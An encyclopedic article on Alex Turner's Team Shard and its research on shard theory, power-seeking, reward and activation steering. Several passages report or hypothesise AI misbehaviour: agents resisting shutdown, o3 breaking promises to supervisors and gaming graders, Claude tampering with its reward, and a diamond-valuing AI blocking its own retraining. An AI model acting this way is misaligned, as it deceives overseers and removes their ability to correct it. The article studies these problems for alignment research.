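# Team Shard, Alex Turner's AI alignment research group

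## The group, its members and Turner's earlier work

Team Shard is a small research group in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, leads it with Alex Cloud. The group works mainly through MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors in numbered cohorts. The group takes its name from shard theory, an account of how training shapes values that Turner and Quintin Pope devised in 2022. Since 2023 it has mostly run experiments on neural networks, first on changing a network's behaviour while it runs and later on controlling what it learns in training.

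A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using many adjustable numbers called parameters. An activation is a value the network computes internally while processing an input. A gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast a measure of error would rise or fall as that parameter increases. Training mostly consists of using the gradient to repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In reinforcement learning, a network acts in an environment, such as a game, and training makes actions that turned out well more likely in future. Reward is the number that determines which computations this training strengthens or weakens. The policy is the trained network that chooses the actions, not the process that trained it. In the mathematical theory Turner worked on first, "policy" more broadly means any rule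 that assigns an action to each situation, whether or not training produced it.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's doctoral research, which ended in 2022, began from the worry that designers will specify the wrong reward. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a robot assistant in a factory that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. Even if the designers correct the mistake at once, the equipment stays broken. The designers need a robot that does its job while avoiding drastic, irreversible actions, without being given a list of everything it must not touch.

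Earlier proposals measured side effects by how much the agent had changed the state of the world, or by how many states it had made unreachable. Turner looked instead at what the agent could still achieve afterwards. On this view, a bomb matters because it ruins people's lives, and the same bomb in an empty desert would hardly count as an impact.

The method gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ besides its main reward function $R$. For each of them, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward of that kind that the agent could expect to collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then acted as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

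$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

The agent then optimises its main reward minus a scaled version of this sum:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{SCALE}(s)} \, \text{PENALTY}(s,a)$$

Here $\text{SCALE}(s)$ is the sum of the values $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. If $\lambda$ is too high, the agent does nothing useful. In the test environments, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which also ended the episode. After that it can achieve none of the auxiliary goals, so the penalty equals $\text{SCALE}(s)$ and the net reward for finishing is $1 - \lambda$. This is 0.33 at the default $\lambda$ of 0.67, and if $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

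The absolute value signs mean that the agent is penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Penalizing gains discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch it off. Hiding from them would raise its ability to achieve nearly everything, compared with doing nothing and being switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize that gain.

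Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds, each with one characteristic side effect, such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner or bumping into a pacing human. They drew the auxiliary reward functions at random, so the functions contained no information about crates or humans, but five of them were enough to make the agent behave carefully. Their explanation is that an agent's ability to reach one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to reach others, so protecting a few arbitrary abilities protects most of the rest.

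The version that learned by trial and error failed only the shutdown test, one of five. In that world the agent could disable an off-switch during either of the first two time steps. Doing nothing at step one still left it able to disable the switch at step two, so the comparison with inaction gave a penalty of only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250 at the discount rate Turner and colleagues used. To fix this, they propose simulating several steps ahead and comparing the outcomes there. Turner later extended the method from grids to a much larger game world, where the policy learned to destroy its targets and leave fragile patterns alone, though its reward did not refer to the patterns.

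### The power-seeking theorems

Attainable utility preservation restrains an agent from gaining power, and in his second project Turner studied why an agent would tend to gain it. Several writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had argued that survival and resources help with almost any goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals would all tend to pursue them. Sceptics replied that this argument attributes human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with proofs about Markov decision processes, which are simple mathematical models made up of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states.

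They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability, starting there, to optimise reward functions drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s) \right]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ under reward function $R$, when each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts. The total would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the fraction in front turns it into something like an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent can only stay put, then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either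 stay or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

For example, an agent might have four possible end states. It reaches one by letting itself be shut down, and it can reach any of the other three by staying on. Its goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run, so only the end state matters. If the four rewards are independent and identically distributed, and ties have probability zero, each end state is best in a quarter of cases, so staying on is optimal in three quarters of them.

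The result does not really depend on chance. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any of the other three end states makes staying on optimal. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three variants that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues generalise this argument to show that when the options available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. Many environments in which an agent can die or be switched off have this structure. Staying on would lose its advantage if the agent counted only the reward at the very next step, because the next state after either action would be equally likely to have the higher reward.

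The theorem concerns optimal policies, and the paper leaves extending it to policies produced by real training to future work. The three quarters in the example is a share of reward functions. It is also the probability that a trained network will resist shutdown only if training picks a reward function in the assumed way and then produces an optimal policy for it. A 2022 follow-up dropped the requirement that policies be optimal and proved similar tendencies for a broader class of decision-making procedures. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also covers the work on attainable utility preservation.

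In October 2024 Turner published reassessments of both projects. He severely criticised the power-seeking papers for treating reward as the agent's goal, an assumption he had since rejected in his essay "Reward is not the optimization target". Writing as TurnTrout, he admitted to sometimes fantasising about retracting "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" so that it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are "practically relevant for forecasting power-seeking behavior from RL training". He did not withdraw the mathematics, and said he remained proud of the 281 theorems he had proved.

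Turner was less critical of attainable utility preservation, though he called its intended uses quaint. He thought a language-model robot that understood its owner wanted a clean room would be unlikely to smash the vases to finish sooner, but might well break them by misjudging the effects of its movements. The method might still help make language-model agents check with a person before taking drastic actions, he thought, but he added that perhaps one could simply ask them to. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), by other researchers, replaces the method's Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs, which yields a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

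### From a 2022 stream to the present group

Team Shard started in 2022 as part of a stream that the alignment researcher John Wentworth mentored in the programme then called SERI MATS. Pope and Michael Einhorn were in the core team, and a loose circle of collaborators around Berkeley also considered themselves members. The team's first project trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. They planned to test it on unfamiliar levels to see whether it pursued coins or the things that had usually accompanied coins in training.

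Turner has been a MATS mentor since winter 2023, and that November he joined Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team as a research scientist. The results that made the group known came from successive MATS cohorts. Steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour when added to its activations, date from MATS 3.0. Gradient routing, which confines what a network learns to chosen parts of it, followed in MATS 6.0 in summer 2024. Cloud was a mentee in that cohort and became co-mentor at the start of MATS 7.0.

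Turner's page for attracting applicants lists where former members went, so it naturally features the successes. Lisa Thiergart, from MATS 3.0, became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, and is now a senior director at the SL5 task force. Cloud took a job at Anthropic and was lead author of the "Subliminal Learning" paper. Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, who worked with Cloud in MATS 6.0, also accepted an offer from Anthropic. Luke Marks went to Redwood Research after MATS 8.0, and several others joined Anthropic's fellows programme.

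Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he left the company on 9 June 2026 because Google had signed a contract with no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to his newsletter, TurnTrout, over 250 DeepMind employees had signed a petition he organised. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Nolan also reported that, under the contract, Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts cited in the article said this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

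The group has continued since Turner's job ended. MATS's current programme entry, *Team Shard*, lists Turner as an independent researcher and Cloud as a member of Anthropic's alignment science staff. Turner is working on training invariants into model behaviour, meaning properties that should hold whatever the prompt. The two mentors invite applicants to look for new techniques or to make shard theory more mathematically rigorous. They will also consider other experimental safety work if it has a clear conceptual motive.

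### How Pope and Turner see the risk

The two founders of shard theory now publicly hold very different views on how dangerous AI is. Pope wrote a series of optimistic essays with Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher. In "AI is easy to control" (2023), they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argue that developers can inspect and adjust every parameter of a network, while parents and teachers pass on their values reasonably well without such access to a child's brain. They also expect networks to learn human values early in training, because those values appear throughout the data. In a second essay, from 2024, they criticize "counting arguments", which infer that a trained AI will probably have bad goals from the fact that most possible goals are bad. Much the same objection would apply to using the four-end-state calculation above as a forecast, since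 it also counts possibilities.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote the most detailed reply to the first essay. He pointed out that having access to every parameter is far from understanding what the parameters do. An easy technical solution would not reassure him either, because somebody could still build an AI without using it. He also asked whether everyone could agree in advance to set the essay aside if powerful AI turns out to be trained differently from current language models. This request seems fair, since much of the essay's argument depends on how networks learn from human data.

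Turner shares some of Pope's technical optimism. In a 2025 talk at Grinnell College, where he had been an undergraduate, he said he did not think getting an AI to prioritise its makers' intended goals was a hard computer science problem. He still put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, and called the figure a gut feeling. He said an AI far more capable than any person, with goals that conflict with ours, could exploit weaknesses in society to gain influence and then stop people from interfering. He also said that companies are racing one another and that nobody can test safety methods on superintelligent systems before those systems exist.

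At a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV on 23 October 2026, Turner gave a higher estimate, putting the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, as EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) and the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) reported. He again described this as an intuitive judgement, not the output of a model. The new figure is much more alarming than the one in the talk, though it does not strictly contradict it, since the earlier 10% was a floor with no time limit. He proposed slowing the largest training runs at the leading companies while smaller laboratories and businesses carried on, and did not call for a general halt.

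## Shard theory and the dispute over what reward does

Shard theory tries to explain how a learning system that receives only crude rewards can develop complicated values. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Shard Theory*, a series of online essays. They started with people, the only known general intelligences that acquire human values, and then applied it to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning.

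### From a sip of juice to a value

The theory makes three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the cortex, the outer part that handles most perception and thought, learns most of its circuits from scratch. Genes influence how its neurons grow and connect but do not wire in detailed knowledge. The second is that the brain learns by self-supervised prediction. It constantly predicts its sensory inputs and corrects itself when it is wrong, which gradually builds a model of the world. The third is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Genes hard-wire a few simple reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar, and when one fires, the brain strengthens the computations that led up to it.

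Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a juice pouch. The baby first gets the pouch into its mouth more or less by accident. The sugar triggers reward, which strengthens something like a reflex to grab a pouch when one is in front of the baby. Later the baby learns to turn towards a pouch it saw a moment ago. Once its model of the world is good enough, it can compare plans by predicting which will end in juice.

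When the reward arrives, the baby's brain is representing the pouch, the hand and the taste. The baby has no concept of its own reward circuitry, so reinforcement strengthens computations about juice. When the baby later makes plans, it favours the ones it predicts will lead to juice. A plan that set off the reward circuit without juice would not particularly appeal to it.

A shard is a set of influences on decisions that came from similar past rewards and become active in certain contexts. The baby's juice shard includes the grabbing reflex, the habit of turning round and the later preference for plans that involve juice. Pope and Turner describe active shards as "bidding" for and against plans, a metaphor for how each shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely. A shard that bids can be as simple as a reflex. When several shards are active, they can jointly shape the choice,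 so a child who wants both juice and company may settle on a plan that provides both.

A reader of the essays pointed out that this closely resembles one account of the lamprey, a primitive fish, in which separate brain regions each specialise in one behaviour and a central structure lets the strongest signal through to the muscles. The resemblance makes the theory more plausible but less original. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong judged that almost none of the theory's true claims were new, because most had already appeared in research on prediction in the brain. The essays also give no equation for how bids combine.

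### The objection from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *The Heritability of Human Values* (2022) that the assumption about the cortex comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a given population that genetic differences account for. Miller cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49%. Political values are about 40% heritable, and studies have found genetic influences on moral and religious values too. Miller also thought shard theory implied that heritability should fall with age, as experience takes over from the circuits present at birth. The heritability of intelligence, however, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

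Pope replied that he would have guessed a heritability of about 50% for most traits, including values. The theory limits how genes can shape values but rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Genes cannot directly wire in a fear of death, for example, because they cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent death once the brain has learned the concept. Genetic differences can still alter the reward circuits or the way the brain learns. Pope added that reward keeps acting throughout life. An untrained reinforcement learning agent behaves randomly, and its behaviour increasingly reflects its reward function during training, so he saw no reason to expect heritability to fall.

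This answers most of Miller's statistical case, since a heritability figure does not identify the mechanism behind it. But if the theory is compatible with almost any figure, the figures cannot support it either. Pope was less convincing when he argued that the genome, at about three billion base pairs, is too small to specify most of the brain. A short program can generate a very large structure if the structure is regular enough. Miller also argued that biologists have learned a great deal about animals and people by asking what a behaviour evolved to do, and shard theory makes little use of that question.

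### Reward as reinforcement

Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (July 2022) extends the juice pouch example to machines. It argues that treating reward as a reinforcement learning agent's goal confuses what the training process does with the trained policy's goals. Textbooks often describe such agents as trying to maximise their reward, and Turner's own earlier power-seeking theorems had also treated reward as the agent's goal.

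The essay is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to how well its actions turned out. The simplest of them updates the policy's parameters $\theta$ like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely. The reward only scales the update, so the policy does not need to receive it as an input or represent it.

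Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does and considers pressing it. It would predict that doing so would train it to press buttons and leave the rubbish where it is, which makes pressing the button a bad plan by the values it has by then.

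Turner called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chose reward over completing the task when it could have only one. He expected capable agents to care somewhat about reward, but thought it unlikely to become their main motive without some specific cause. He did not claim that training could never produce a reward optimiser.

One counterargument is that training selects for policies that get high reward, so it should eventually produce policies that seek reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Training also selects just as strongly for policies that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a game, a policy that seeks red objects will score as well as one that seeks reward.

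The writer Gwern raised a stronger objection, about what the trained policy itself can learn to do. He describes a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs, trained with the update rule above, learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. Suppose instead that a network receives its own reward history as input, and that the levers are swapped many times during training. Once its parameters are frozen, this network will pull the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switch. It has learned a procedure for finding reward, although the rule that trained it only reinforced actions.

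Gwern's example shows that knowing a training algorithm reinforces past behaviour is not enough to infer what the resulting policy pursues. It does not quite produce a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because pulling the rewarded lever is both the task and the way to get reward. The concern is greater for model-based algorithms, which predict the consequences of actions and search for those with the highest expected reward. Turner accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined this way, would seize control of its reward, but he considered AIXI irrelevant to real systems. A cognitive neuroscientist replied that people plan with models when a decision matters, and that any AI worth worrying about probably will too.

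### Reward hacking and the evidence since 2025

By 2025, language models were often cheating on their tasks, for instance by writing code that contained the expected test answers instead of computing them. Researchers call this reward hacking, and many people asked Turner whether it had proved him wrong. In a post that December, he replied that the term covers both specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to satisfy a test, and reward optimisation, in which a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He said his essay was only about reward optimisation.

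Turner restated the essay as three claims: reward is not by definition what a trained system optimises, reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimise their reward signal. As evidence for the third claim, which is empirical, he cited an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to tamper with its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that controlling its reward was not the model's main goal. As he acknowledged, it provides little evidence about models that choose ordinary actions because those actions score well.

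Turner also withdrew one of his earlier arguments. He had reasoned that an agent would form its main values before it knew what reward was, as a child does. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. That text also describes clever AIs as seeking reward, and models may come to imitate the stereotype. Turner considered reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022, but still predicted that it would not arise spontaneously. A published result would refute this prediction if it showed a model that, as a result of standard training, chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied contexts and tries to influence the reward signal itself. Refuting a second prediction would also require evidence that the behaviour did not come from training on text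 about misbehaving AIs.

The most relevant evidence since then comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. When a grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, rewards exactly what the developers want, nobody can tell from behaviour which of the two the model is following. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers some feature $f$ while another authority $D$, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.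 The measure is the difference in how often the two copies' outputs have the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Højmark and colleagues first used trivial features of code, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one long reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little.

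They then created a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

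The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. So its behaviour changed mostly because it learned that the grader valued honesty, even though the same documents told it that OpenAI's leadership did not. A separate test used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On one coding feature, the average gap was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises.

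These results do not refute Turner's claim, because the study uses a broader definition of reward-seeking. It counts any model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the grader rewards, whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Turner denied only that reward would become the main thing a model values. The experiments also rarely force a choice between reward and the task. A model that breaks its promise both finishes the task and pleases the grader, and code works equally well with either kind of quotation mark.

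A closer example appears in the researchers' summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, next to a stray note that a grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4. They chose this transcript for its clarity, so it does not show how common such behaviour is. Across their targeted tests, the early and late versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts. Even so, the findings weaken the reassurance that many readers took from Turner's essay, because a model can be dishonest when it expects a reward for it, whether or not it ultimately values reward.

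### What Turner concluded for alignment

Researchers often divide alignment into an outer problem, writing a reward function that captures what the designers want, and an inner problem, getting the trained system to pursue that function. Turner argues that this turns one hard problem into two harder ones, because a reward function that is safe for a powerful system to maximise must have no exploitable errors, and training does not naturally make a system care about exactly that function. He thinks reward only has to produce good values, which it can do without describing them perfectly. He objects for similar reasons to building agents that aim for a high score from a grader, since they have every incentive to look for plans that fool it. By contrast, someone who wants to spend time with friends does not want a plan that only makes them believe they are doing so. The o3 results suggest that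 training can push a model some way towards grader-seeking even if nobody designs it to do that. In "Dreams of AI alignment" and "Think carefully before calling RL policies 'agents'", Turner also warned that loaded technical terms can lead researchers to assume what they should demonstrate.

### The diamond proposal

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) uses a story to describe how this approach might work in practice. The aim is an AI that values diamonds and keeps valuing them as it becomes far more intelligent than people. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are much simpler. The AI in the story kills everyone, which Turner allows because he is only asking whether it ends up valuing diamonds.

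Training begins with a large network that has learned about the world by prediction and learned to control a robot by imitating people. Its trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds. They swap in sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects and penalise it for approaching those, so that the concept of a diamond best predicts reward. Turner thinks this works early on because the agent does not yet understand its training and so cannot fake its preferences. The tasks then get harder, from walking across a room to winning at chess and solving mazes. Each ends with a diamond and a reward, so the diamond shard grows stronger in many contexts. Weaker shards also form, for power, games, human approval and reward itself.

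Eventually the agent understands that further training could change its values, which is called value drift. If diamonds are still its main concern, it predicts that caring less about them would lead to fewer diamonds, so it acts to prevent the change. It might test each update on an isolated copy of itself, go back to an earlier version if its values have shifted, or briefly set its learning rate to zero. Finally, its shards settle their conflicts by agreeing on a single consistent set of goals, in which diamonds are prominent.

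Nate Soares of MIRI doubted nearly every step. He argued first that training on diamonds alone would produce an unintelligent robot, while tasks hard enough to teach a robot to think would also reward goals such as understanding the world. Turner pointed to the chess games and mazes, and agreed that other shards would form alongside the diamond shard.

Soares also expected the agent to come to value near misses, such as glittering things or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why it would not value these in addition to diamonds, but agreed that a badly formed diamond shard was one of the most likely ways for the plan to fail. He thought fairly simple changes to training might fix this problem.

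Even if the AI did acquire a diamond-like goal, Soares thought it would probably fill the universe with something that was not diamond. Turner answered that a strong diamond shard would weigh against any such plan. Soares added that MIRI's original diamond problem asks for a system that definitely maximises diamonds, and that Turner's recipe would teach researchers little about how to aim a mind at a target. Turner said he had never claimed to solve that problem and thought it badly chosen. He noted that deep learning is a useful recipe for computer vision even though its users cannot say in advance how the resulting network will work.

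Turner later changed his mind about language models, which creates another difficulty for the proposal. It relies on an early period when the agent does not understand its training. A network that has already been trained on many texts about machine learning might never go through such a period, and could then behave as its trainers want without valuing diamonds.

Soares's most serious objection is that when people reflect on their conflicting values, the strongest does not always win. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel slightly uneasy about it, and decide on reflection that the unease was right. Turner replied that an agent whose decisions depend mainly on diamonds would reject any new set of goals that produced fewer of them. This assumes that the diamond shard still dominates when the agent examines its own values, but a shard that dominates in mazes might have little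 influence then. One commenter suggested that power-seeking would have an advantage because it is tied to the planning machinery that does the reflecting, while the desire for diamonds might resemble a craving for ice cream that a person feels but does not endorse. Another proposed rewarding the agent for reaching pro-diamond conclusions when it reflects, though an agent that understood its training could learn merely to report them. Turner called the problem a live worry, and the theory still has no rule for predicting which shards would survive reflection.

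## Steering networks by editing their activations

If values are made of shards, which are separate influences on decisions that become active in different contexts, then it should be possible to find some of them inside a trained network. Turner's MATS team looked for shards in early 2023 in a small network that solves mazes. They found that they could change where it went in the maze by changing its activations while it ran, and they soon tried the same method on language models.

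### The maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, a type common in image recognition. It sees the whole maze from above, has no memory, and moves a mouse that always starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads to any square. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block at the top right, and reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

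When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes went to the top-right corner, and in some mazes reached neither. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the network still moves through mazes competently, but often towards something its designers did not intend.

Mini and colleagues tried to predict which way the mouse would go. They used 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using only three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two squares. The greater each distance, the less likely the mouse was to go for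 the cheese.

The last of these matters most for shard theory. An agent that simply maximised reward, with later rewards counting for less, would respond to how many steps away the cheese was, not how close it looked. Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether visual closeness had an effect of its own. He reasoned that a cheese shard should be most active in situations like those where the mouse had found cheese before. The evidence for this effect is weak. The two distances between the decision square and the cheese are closely correlated, and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, leaving it out made no difference. The distance from the cheese to the corner is clearly more important, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it.

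Before the team published any results, TurnTrout's *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* asked readers to predict them. One question was how likely it was that the team could easily send the mouse to a range of chosen places, in at least three quarters of random mazes, by editing at most 0.01% of the activations. Answers ranged from 1% to 40%. One reader gave an 80% chance that the network planned towards a single objective, while another reader was 99% sure it would be something weirder than either one goal or several. The reader who most accurately described the mouse's behaviour had already talked to the team about its results. One commenter suggested that people also write down what they would expect if their assumptions were false, because otherwise they could explain away a failed prediction and keep the assumption behind it.

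### The cheese vector and the +5.5 edit

The first edit the team tried was Turner's idea. They ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, with the mouse at its starting square, and removed the cheese from one of them. The cheese vector is the difference between the two sets of activations at a layer about halfway through the network:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = \text{Activ}(m, x_{\text{cheese}}, x_{\text{start}}) - \text{Activ}(m, \varnothing, x_{\text{start}})$$

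Here $m$ is the layout of the maze, $x_{\text{cheese}}$ and $x_{\text{start}}$ are the positions of the cheese and the mouse, and $\varnothing$ means no cheese. The team's first report, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, gives a toy example with two activations. If these activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the vector is (1, 1). The real vector has 32,768 entries.

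The team subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step the mouse took. At the starting square, this gives the activations for a maze without cheese by definition, but it isn't guaranteed to give a sensible result anywhere else. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of a similar size instead only made its movements incoherent.

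Adding the vector had almost no effect. Peli Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at one spot. Subtracting it hides the cheese, whereas adding it does little because the network already detects the cheese. This would also explain why a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first maze. The explanation is incomplete, since in a few mazes the mouse behaved differently after the subtraction than it did in the same maze without cheese.

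The second edit, made at the same layer, was more precise. The layer's activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The team found eleven channels whose high values track the cheese's location. When they set a single activation in one of them, channel 55, to +5.5, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for locations near the mouse's usual route to the top right. Turner's rough guess was that editing about eleven activations would draw the mouse to the top-left corner half the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it that the team did not find.

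These results suggest that the network has several goals that depend on context. They also support Turner's view that training need not produce a goal that maximises reward. The network learned to go to the top-right corner even though this did not reliably earn reward in training, where the cheese could be on any of 25 squares. A single goal could still explain the behaviour if it were complicated enough. The team suggested, for example, an agent that values being near the corner, gets a bonus for cheese and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubted that this would fit the data but had not tested it.

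One reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation, when it might just record where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations like this one. That is true, but the difference between a motivation and a belief matters for control. The objection in a follow-up comment was that editing beliefs would not reliably control a clever agent with complicated plans, because nobody could tell which belief would lead to which behaviour. Turner agreed, and said he was more interested in how training produces goals.

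The study cannot show whether shard theory holds for larger systems. Its network has no memory and reacts to one picture at a time, so the results don't establish whether a system that plans far ahead would still have separate, competing goals. Another commenter predicted that as such networks got better at finding cheese, a single goal would describe them more accurately than a set of shards. A 2024 follow-up, *Exploring shard-like behavior*, still called the mechanistic definition of a shard an open question, so it is hard to say what finding one in a language model would involve.

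### Activation addition in GPT-2-XL

In the first maze report, Turner also proposed the "algebraic value-editing conjecture". He suggested that one might make a language model nicer by computing a "niceness vector" from its activations on nice and not-nice text, then adding that vector to its activations. He first put the chance of quickly changing a language model's values this way at 60%. He lowered that estimate to 35% when some other vectors failed on the maze network, then raised it to 65% after further results.

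Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, tried the idea on GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had released in 2019. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of activations, 1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, and each layer adds something to that list. Activation addition works as follows:

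1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one if necessary so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer $l$. Call them $\mathbf{h}^l_+$ and $\mathbf{h}^l_-$.
3. Subtract the second set from the first to get the steering vector, and multiply it by a coefficient $c$ that sets its strength.
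4. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer $l$, add the scaled vector to the activations of the first few tokens, and let the model finish as usual.

At the chosen tokens, the activations that enter the layer become:

$$\mathbf{h}^l_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{h}^l + c \, (\mathbf{h}^l_+ - \mathbf{h}^l_-)$$

The model's parameters stay the same. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the ordinary model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

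The term "steering vector" comes from Nishant Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 found vectors that made a language model reproduce chosen sentences almost exactly. They found each vector by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in training. Turner and colleagues needed only to run the model twice and subtract one set of activations from the other.

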